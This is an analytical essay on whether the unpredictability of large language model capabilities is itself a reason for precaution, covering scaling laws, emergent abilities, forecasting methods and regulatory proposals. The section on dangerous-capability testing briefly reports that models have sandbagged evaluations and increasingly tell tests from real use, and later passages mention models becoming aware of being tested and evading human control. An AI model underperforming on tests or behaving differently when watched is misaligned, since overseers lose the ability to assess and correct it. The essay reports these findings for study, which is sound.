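# Whether the Unpredictability of AI Capabilities Is a Reason for Precaution in Itself

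## What can and cannot be known about a model in advance

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and, increasingly, actions on a computer. They learn these abilities from very large collections of examples instead of having them programmed line by line. A developer chooses the data, model size and computing power, trains the model for weeks or months, and then tests it to find out what it can do. Some of the model's properties can be predicted before training begins, but others cannot. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this combination paradoxical and argued that the predictable properties drive companies to build larger models, while the unpredictable ones make the consequences hard to foresee.

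Governments and companies must decide how careful to be with systems whose abilities they cannot list in advance. Some researchers and policymakers think this inability is itself a reason for precaution. Others think forecasts are good enough to plan by, and still others think ignorance alone does not favour any policy over another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

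### Training and loss

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting "base model" has wide knowledge but doesn't reliably respond the way users want. Post-training covers everything after that. Developers show the base model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics and code. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer.

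The standard measure of pretraining is the loss on text that the model never sees in training. This pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, which means that the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training a predictor as equivalent to training a compressor, since anyone who can predict a text well can also store it in less space. Loss figures are comparable only for the same test text, split into tokens in the same way. The blogger Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's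 models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better.

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and this is what makes it forecastable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

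L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

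The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. An earlier model, Gopher, used roughly the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher, as the formula predicts.

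Even this forecast has limits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected constants barely change Chinchilla's predicted loss, at 1.97, but they raise E from 1.69 to 1.82, so the loss still open to improvement drops from about 0.25 to about 0.16. Two fits can therefore give nearly the same prediction for a model of the size already tested and quite different predictions for a far larger one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) measured this weakness directly and found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted run widened. Trends over calendar time are even less reliable, because developers keep changing their methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration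 in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Subject to those reservations, developers can forecast a future model's loss better than any of its other properties. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though it does not measure what reinforcement learning adds.

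### From loss to tasks

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula gives only the difference in loss between the two models, which is less than 0.06. To forecast a test score, one also needs a second curve that relates loss to score, and most of the difficulty lies in that curve.

Loss is an average over a wide range of text, and any one task is a small part of that range. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. Performance on one task can change quickly while the average barely moves. GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter version got it right 80% of the time. Researchers call this an emergent ability. Averaging also discards information,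 so two models can have the same loss but quite different patterns of error, as Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. Those patterns may correspond to different abilities.

Task scores are often hard to predict from a model's loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Small, apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Hu and colleagues gave the usual S-shaped curve the true future loss, so that only the step from loss to score could go wrong, and it still missed by an average of 3.56 percentage points over 66 tasks. On MMLU it missed by 3.57 points, only slightly less than the 3.87 points from always guessing the average score of earlier training runs.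 Their own method, a small neural network that predicts the rest of a training run from its first fifth, cut the overall error to 1.99 points. Forecasts can therefore improve, at least for models of up to 12 billion parameters and tasks that have already been defined.

Loss and capability are still connected. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, provided that the pretraining data stay the same. Loss then determines what a base model can do, but a developer does not know what those capabilities are until someone has built a model with that loss. Pachocki expects transformative abilities from models with slightly lower loss than today's, and adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

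### Three kinds of ignorance

"Unpredictable" covers several situations in this debate, and people often move between them without notice.

Before training, a developer does not know which tasks the model will be able to do. The developer learns more during the run and can test the model once it is trained. Better forecasting and periodic tests during training help, as does a safety margin. To create one, the developer or a regulator makes safeguards compulsory at a point well below the capability they fear, so that a jump larger than forecast still falls short of it. They have to choose the margin before the run, based only on the forecast.

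Testers can also miss things that a finished model can do. For severe harms, developers rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable such harm. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means bringing out what the model can already do through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a little further training on chosen examples) or more computing time per answer. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't bring it out, which is why Bengio and colleagues find it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task. They also report that models have underperformed in experimental evaluations, a pattern called sandbagging, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Tests can also overestimate a model. If the test questions were in its training data,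 it will score too high, and good benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in ordinary work.

This problem concerns a model that already exists, so forecasting research does not help. Testers need more time, deeper access and better ways to elicit the model's capabilities, and where doubt remains, the developer can act as though the test had found the capability. Several companies did this in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

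Users learn things about a model after release that neither forecasters nor testers knew. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had fine-tuned for the game. Players discovered that the right inputs would get it to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues describe it as a product for one purpose that carried the full range of GPT-3's capabilities. They think that even after training, creators and users may be unaware of most of what a model can do. Users also connect models to new tools and train them further, so the model in use often differs somewhat from the one the developer tested. The remedies are staged release to limited groups, monitoring, incident reporting, and the power to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download gives up most of that power.

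Confusing these situations leads to bad arguments. The AI Dungeon story is poor support for limiting the size of training runs, because even a perfect forecast of GPT-3's test scores would not have shown what players would type. Postponing a training run does not help users make discoveries sooner, since they make them only by using the model. A staged release does not protect against harm that arises inside the company, where staff may use a model long before the public does.

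### Two summary measures

Single benchmarks are a poor way to track progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that each one covers a narrow part of what models do and soon saturates, meaning the best models all score near the top. Forecasters have turned to two broader measures.

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI from 41 benchmarks. Its statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. The method uses cases in which several models took the same tests to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, and a model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI likens the result to an IQ score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130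 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which includes many of its own benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series of these estimates. For the leading systems that Bengio and colleagues surveyed, the horizon in software work was just over two hours, but it fell to 25 minutes when the required success rate was 80%. Which figure matters depends on the user. An attacker who can easily try again may accept a 50% success rate, whereas a firm that wants to leave a model unattended needs a much higher one.

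The two measures move roughly together. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The index is coarse by that standard. Epoch AI gives Google's November 2025 model, Gemini 3 Pro, a score of 154 with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158, which is wider than a whole doubling even though people could already test the model. The trend can also change, as it did in April 2024, when the top ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast. A more basic limitation is that both measures, like loss, describe a general level of capability. A highly specialised model may have a low ECI score and yet be very capable in its own field, which is a problem if the field is virology.

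### Risk, deep uncertainty and the question

Decision theorists distinguish risk from deep uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities are known, as they are for a roll of dice or for an insurer with long records of deaths. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give well-founded probabilities to the outcomes, or sometimes even list the outcomes.

Forecasts about AI models fall at different points between these two extremes. The neural network of Hu and colleagues gives a range with each prediction. These ranges were meant to contain the true score 80% of the time and did so 77.6% of the time, so for familiar tasks and small models a forecaster faces something close to ordinary risk. The longer-run course of AI seems harder to assign probabilities to. Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to accelerating progress, and report little agreement among experts on which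 is the most likely. Assigning a probability to an ability that no one has yet thought to test for is harder still, because there is no record of past forecasts to check it against.

Much of the case for caution does not require treating unpredictability as a separate reason. If a model might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, the chance of that and the number of deaths are reasons for care, and if ignorance makes the chance higher, a competent estimate already includes the increase. The disputed claim is that unpredictability is a further reason for caution even after the likelihood and size of the harm have been weighed. Suppose that two companies each plan to train a model, and that the best available estimate in both cases is a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same catastrophe. The first company's estimate is based on a long run of forecasts that came out close to the truth, while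 the second's is a guess about abilities that nobody can foresee. If the disputed claim is right, the second company has more reason for caution than the first, even though the likelihood and size of the harm are the same.

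## The case that unpredictability is itself a reason for precaution

People who see unpredictability as a reason for caution often begin with the incentives of the companies that train the models. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that scaling laws turned model development from trial and error into something closer to engineering. A company can calculate what it will cost to reach a given loss. Lower loss tends to go with better average performance across many tasks, so the company can also estimate its return. It doesn't need to know which applications will succeed, because its revenue depends on the broad average. Most speculative research doesn't offer investors this kind of predictability. Scientific interest and prestige also motivate developers, and about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organisations in several countries announced models of similar size in quick succession.

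Ignorance about capabilities doesn't slow companies down by itself, partly because investors usually hold back when they doubt the return, and scaling laws reduce that doubt. The model's specific capabilities remain uncertain, and if one of them is dangerous, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

### Abilities that small models did not show

Ganguli and colleagues drew on published results for three tasks. On three-digit addition, only the largest GPT-3 model did well, although a version with 13 billion parameters was already right 8% of the time. On the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. On writing computer programs, a family of Google models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, the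 share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

These examples vary in strength. The two Gopher results come from models that differ in size by a factor of more than 45, so they fit a steady improvement as well as a sudden one. Programming ability jumped when model size only doubled, but the larger model still failed 87% of the time. Addition is the most striking case, but a developer who saw 8% accuracy at 13 billion parameters had some warning. None of the three abilities is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues called them "relatively anodyne" but argued that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, absent from small models and difficult to anticipate in large ones.

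They also tested an ability that many people consider harmful in itself, predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend. The models read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. They weren't built for this task, but their accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%. COMPAS, an algorithm designed for the task, reached 66%. The largest model also showed a racial bias. When the descriptions included race, its false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

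Ganguli and colleagues concluded that large models probably have many other undiscovered skills that are harmful or biased. The experiment is more worrying than the addition result, but it illustrates a different problem, which is that few people would think to ask a language model for a prediction about a defendant. The bias increased smoothly with size from about 12 billion parameters upwards, and the toxicity of the models' text also rose smoothly. A developer who had thought to measure either one could have followed the trend.

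They did not recommend a halt. They expected companies to keep building and releasing large models despite the potential for harm, and one of their proposals was experimental infrastructure that would let academics and governments study such models too. They acknowledged that giving more people access to large amounts of computing power could increase some risks.

### From surprise to regulation

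Others thought the same ignorance was a reason to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories complained that nobody, including the systems' builders, could understand, predict or reliably control them. They wanted companies to build powerful systems only when there was confidence that the effects would be good and the risks manageable.

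That standard puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that cannot predict a model's capabilities can hardly be confident about its effects, so ignorance may be enough to stop a training run. The signatories named harms, including automated propaganda and loss of human control, but their standard does not require anyone to show that a particular harm is likely.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. Such capabilities can arise during development and after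 release without anyone predicting or detecting them, which they called the "unexpected capabilities problem."

They gave several reasons for expecting this. They noted that models had improved suddenly at tasks as different as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, but also that researchers dispute how to interpret such jumps. There are too many possible tasks for anyone to test them all. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, sometimes just by asking it to reason step by step. Professional forecasters had underestimated progress, with GPT-4 scoring well above their predictions on MMLU.

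In this account, unexpected capabilities matter more because developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and because models spread. Developers can't design a safeguard for a particular capability if they don't know the model has it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. A developer may therefore learn that a model is dangerous only after losing control of who has it.

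Anderljung and colleagues concluded that "it would be prudent for regulators to assume" that the next generation of leading models could be capable enough to warrant regulation, because it is hard to predict which models will be dangerous and existing models already have significant abilities. The word "could" makes the assumption easy to accept, since anyone who cannot tell whether a model will be dangerous must allow that it could be. Whether that possibility warrants regulation depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the regulation would be.

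Many AI rules apply to particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure, but a regulator who doesn't know what a model can do cannot know which uses to cover. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules that apply to the model itself, from development through to changes after release. They suggested starting with models trained with very large amounts of computing power and mentioned 10^26 operations as a possible threshold. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a system that searches for toxic molecules, because the harm from these is foreseeable and they thought targeted laws might suit it better.

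Companies would have to register and report their work on frontier models, and a government body would enforce safety standards, possibly through licences. Before releasing a model, companies would test it for dangerous capabilities and assess how well they could control it, and outside experts would also examine it. The results would determine whether the company could release the model and with what safeguards. The company would repeat the assessment if significant new information emerged later.

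Much of this is meant to reduce ignorance, and it would make sense even to someone who thinks most surprises will be harmless. Some of the stricter standards, which the authors said still needed development, respond more directly to unpredictability. Two of these were that developers should avoid large jumps in capability between model generations and that they should assess risks before training begins.

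Similar reasoning soon appeared in the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit. The paper warned that the capabilities of current models "may be greater than we have been able to assess". It also said that performance on specific real-world problems was much harder to predict than average performance, and that frontier AI "has involved many examples of surprising capabilities, unanticipated by model developers before training". But it concluded only that more research into the risks was necessary, and a disclaimer stated that it did not represent government policy, so it did not commit the government to any precaution.

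### Expecting a capability without knowing which

Ganguli and colleagues used predictable loss to explain why companies keep building, whereas Pachocki used it in November 2026 to argue that companies should prepare for capabilities they cannot yet name. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's essay included previously unpublished losses of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI measured these losses on its internal source code, so they cannot be compared with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, listed them alongside the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The table adds the corresponding perplexities and the range that Pachocki expects to matter next.

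| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 | Useful written step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for later reasoning models |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below about 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | about 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
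| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | "Further transformative capabilities", not specified |

Pachocki thinks new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression, which is the same as lower loss. Extrapolating from this record, he expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

Recent events at OpenAI seem to have made the question urgent for him. According to Cornelißen, soon after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open math problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, perhaps as early as 2027, and doubts that work on aligning and monitoring models would keep up. He notes that nobody knows how low loss can go. Near that minimum, a small reduction in loss could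 correspond to a large jump in capability.

The record behind the extrapolation is short, comes from one company, and includes a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. Large gains can evidently come with almost no fall in loss. This doesn't undermine Pachocki's inference, which requires only that lower loss brings new capabilities. But a company that watched only for the 0.68 to 0.70 range could miss surprises that come from other sources.

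Mowshowitz quotes a response to OpenAI's graph from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph's vertical axis. People outside OpenAI could hardly have made such predictions, since they had not seen the numbers on that axis. The comment matters more for people inside the company, and Pachocki's admission about the next range of loss is consistent with it. But an absence of predictions is weaker evidence than a record of failed ones, because it may mean either that the task is impossible or that few people with the data seriously tried.

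### The argument in premises

These authors reach different conclusions, but most of what they say fits into one argument:

1. Companies can forecast that a planned model will have lower loss than earlier ones, and they have strong incentives to build it.
2. A model with lower loss will have new capabilities.
3. Nobody can say in advance which capabilities these will be, or at what loss each will appear.
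4. Some of the capabilities the model might gain would enable severe harm.
5. Developers may fail to discover such a capability, or to contain it, before someone causes harm with it.
6. Precautions taken in advance would reduce the expected harm by enough to justify their cost.
7. Developers and governments should therefore take precautions before they know what the model can do.

Most of the evidence about addition, exams and loss curves supports the first three premises, but those premises don't justify precaution on their own. The solutions to open mathematical problems that began to appear at OpenAI were a capability surprise, and many people would want more surprises of that kind. The argument also depends on severe harm being possible, and examples of models suddenly learning harmless tasks can't show that it is.

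Evidence for severe harm has to come from elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues cite a drug-discovery system that researchers deliberately set to look for toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The example shows that software can help with something very dangerous, but it doesn't support the premise about unpredictability, because the researchers chose the purpose. The system was also too narrow to count as frontier AI under the paper's own definition.

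The premise about discovery and containment is also easy to overlook. If developers could find every new capability on the first day of testing and easily withdraw it, failing to predict it would matter much less. Anderljung and colleagues defend this premise explicitly, with evidence that users find new abilities after release and that models spread beyond their developers' control. Pachocki also defends it in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, where he expects the main methods of auditing models for alignment to deteriorate further while models become more aware that they are being tested or trained.

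### A weak version and a strong one

In the weak version of the argument, unpredictability strengthens a reason for caution that already exists because severe harm is possible. If developers cannot rule out a dangerous capability, the estimated chance of harm should be higher than if they could. They also cannot prepare safeguards for that capability, and others, such as people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks, get less time to prepare. All of these effects make harm more likely or more severe, so once an estimate includes them, unpredictability adds no further reason for caution.

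The strong version also needs the premise that when two models are equally likely to cause the same amount of harm, the less predictable one calls for more care, as in the example of the two companies whose estimates were both one in a thousand.

Ganguli and colleagues need only the weak version of the claim. They worry that unpredictable skills may be harmful, and better access for researchers is a sensible response even if unpredictability is not itself a reason for precaution. The UK paper's case for research depends on even less, since research can be worthwhile whenever the possible harms are serious and poorly understood.

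Anderljung and colleagues also rely on the weak version, although their phrase "prudent to assume" can sound like a general principle about the unknown. They built severe harm into their definition of frontier AI, and they cited the abilities that models already had alongside the difficulty of prediction. Unpredictability matters most in their choice of policy, where it is their reason to regulate general models throughout development and use instead of writing a separate rule for each dangerous application.

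The pause letter comes closest to the strong version. It would require developers to be confident about a system's effects before they build it, so a company with no idea what its model will do fails the test even when its best estimate of harm is low. The signatories could still defend the pause on weaker grounds, by arguing that the harms they listed were likely enough to justify a six-month delay. They would then have to give some estimate of the harm, which the confidence standard lets them avoid.

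Pachocki's argument is the weak version, although it resembles the strong one in naming no particular harm from the "transformative" capabilities he expects. He proposes common limits that would last until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, and he does not require them to get better at predicting capabilities. Developers with a good enough monitor could go past the first limit while knowing no more than before about what the next model could do. The reason for the limit is therefore that a powerful model might do harm without anyone noticing, and unpredictability makes that worse. The argument assumes, without saying so, that at least some of the transformative capabilities would be dangerous without good monitoring.

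Yudkowsky's comment supports only the premise that nobody can say which capabilities will appear at which loss. He makes no claim there about harm or policy, so the comment fits either version of the argument. Davidmanheim, in a comment under his own post, calls for a full stop to all training until there are agreed rules, "given that we're uncertain and the risk is high". He relies on uncertainty and high risk together, so this is the weak version again, but he draws a far more demanding policy from it than Pachocki did. How strict a policy an author supports evidently depends much more on how large he thinks the risk is than on which version of the argument he uses.

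The strong version still has some merit. A company with a long record of accurate forecasts can show outsiders why they should trust its one-in-a-thousand estimate, but a company that arrives at the same number by guessing cannot. The people exposed to the risk usually had no part in the guess, so they might reasonably ask the second company for more protection even though the estimates are the same. A critic could reply that if the guess might be too low, the company should raise it, which would reduce the complaint to the weak version. To resist that reply, a defender has to hold that no single number can represent this kind of ignorance, and then needs a way of making decisions without one, such as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

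## The case that capabilities can be forecast well enough to plan by

The argument for precaution depends on the premise that nobody can predict a new model's capabilities, which many researchers consider too pessimistic. They think developers should forecast how well a planned model will do on the tasks that matter and give an error range for each forecast. Companies and governments can then act on those forecasts, much as a water authority acts on a flood forecast it knows to be inexact. Unpredictability becomes a matter of degree, and planners leave a larger safety margin when the error range is wider. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early statement of this aim. The company thought accurate forecasts of capabilities were important for safety, planned to register them before large training runs, and hoped the whole field would adopt the goal.

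Loss forecasts come early enough and are often accurate, but nobody can tell from a loss figure whether a model will help someone attack a power grid. The view therefore stands or falls on whether forecasters can predict task scores from scale, meaning the parameters, data and computing power that go into a model. (Extrapolating scores by release date is a different method with a record of its own.)

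### Sudden jumps and how testers score them

Evidence published in 2022 seemed to count against forecasting capabilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. One was arithmetic, which improved abruptly in GPT-3 and, at about 10^23 training operations, in Google's LaMDA models. Some techniques also helped only large models. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and began to help only in models trained with about 10^23 operations.

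On a test called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, and it beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The lack of improvement up to GPT-3's size had misled even the model's own developers. The model size needed for an ability can also change. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to do much better than guessing on MMLU, while Chinchilla, trained on more data, needed 70 billion.

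Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first, so neither rewards an answer that is nearly right.

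Their explanation starts from a smooth fall in loss. Suppose that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

As a model's loss falls, the probability p of getting one token right, e^(−loss), rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer needs n correct tokens and errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is p^n. When n is large, p^n stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even though p grows smoothly.

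The same arithmetic applies to any task made of steps. The following figures are for a task that needs 50 correct steps.

| Accuracy per step | Expected wrong steps out of 50 | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

Each row adds three points of per-step accuracy. This progress looks steady to a tester who counts wrong steps, but one who counts only perfect answers sees almost none and then a sudden jump. Small test sets make this worse because a model with a 0.5% chance of solving each problem has about a 60% chance of failing all 100, so the tester would probably record that it lacks the ability altogether.

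Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested whether the choice of score explained sudden jumps in GPT-3 models' performance on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the models' answers but scored them by how many digits were wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the original, stricter score but used many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

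Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answer improved in small models whose accuracy was still flat. They pointed out that this did not let anyone predict at what scale accuracy would rise. Wei's and Schaeffer's groups agreed about much of the data but disagreed about how far it should reassure people. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer agreed that larger models perform better but saw no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

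### When harm needs every step

Scoring a model more leniently doesn't change what it can do. If an attack needs 50 correct steps and fails when one goes wrong, the strict score is the right measure of danger, and a rise from 0.5% to 60% is a real and sudden increase in that danger. Even if the number of wrong steps had fallen smoothly, that would be little comfort to a government that learned of the rise only afterwards.

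The reply does help in another way, by separating sharpness from unpredictability. A leap that follows from steady progress on each step is sharp, but someone who measures the steps can predict it. But small errors in the forecast for each step grow into large errors in the forecast for the whole task. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.96 per step, give or take 0.03, can only place the chance of full success between 2.7% and 60%. An error of three points is not unusual in this field. The S-shaped curves that Hu and colleagues tested missed task scores by slightly more than that on average, even when given the true future loss.

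Real tasks also depart from the formula, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledged that their own assumption of independent errors may not hold exactly. Some departures make the danger arrive sooner than the formula predicts. An attacker may be able to do the hardest steps himself, or may keep trying. With a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, provided that the failures don't stop him and he can recognise the success. Other departures hide the danger. Suppose a model performs 49 of the 50 steps perfectly and always fails at the last one. Its average accuracy is 0.98, from which the formula gives a 36% chance of success, but the true chance is zero. It will stay at zero until a later model learns that one step, and then leap to near certainty. Testers can't foresee this from an average over steps, so they need to know which step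 is the bottleneck.

Some evidence also suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, using scores that give partial credit, such as the probability the model gives to the right option. Performance still improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in the loss on single examples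 and in models' internal representations.

Much of that later evidence concerns changes during one training run, while the original dispute was about differences between small and large models, so it doesn't settle how often a larger model will surprise its developer. It does show that choosing a better score won't make every ability predictable. Because loss can be forecast, a loss threshold is useful to a forecaster who already knows where it is, but someone has to train a model past the threshold to find it.

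### Early forecasts that worked

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts in 2023, for GPT-4. It predicted the model's final loss by fitting a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is computing power, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much as GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss fell very close to the curve.

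OpenAI also predicted part of the score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python programs. It registered its forecasts before training had finished, basing them on models trained with at most one thousandth of the computing power. It found that the average negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of C. Taking logarithms undoes the compounding in the 50-step example. The negative logarithm of the success rate there is 50 times the loss per step, so it falls smoothly from 5.3 to 0.5 while the success rate jumps from 0.5% to 60%.

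OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The omission matters more than that error because the method needs every small model to solve each problem at least once in a large number of attempts, since it uses the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero. The method therefore works for things that small models can already do occasionally. OpenAI acknowledged that some other capabilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

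Allowing more attempts can extend the method. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a similar curve to describe the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries, and finds that k affects how predictable the score is. A model that rarely succeeds on the first try may succeed often enough in a hundred tries to show a trend.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training any models. They gathered benchmark results for about 100 public ones and looked for patterns. For 77 base models from 21 families, three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a general level of ability, explained nearly 80%. The other two corresponded roughly to reasoning and programming. They then assumed two relationships:

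S ≈ θ log C + ν

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + a

S is a model's position on the few underlying factors, and C is its training computation. The values of θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same computing power. E is the error rate on a harder task, and σ⁻¹ converts it to log-odds, so the error rate follows a sigmoid curve as S changes. Ruan and colleagues had many more models than a single family provides, so they could fill in the apparently empty range before a jump. Several abilities previously called emergent followed smooth curves, which they could predict using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

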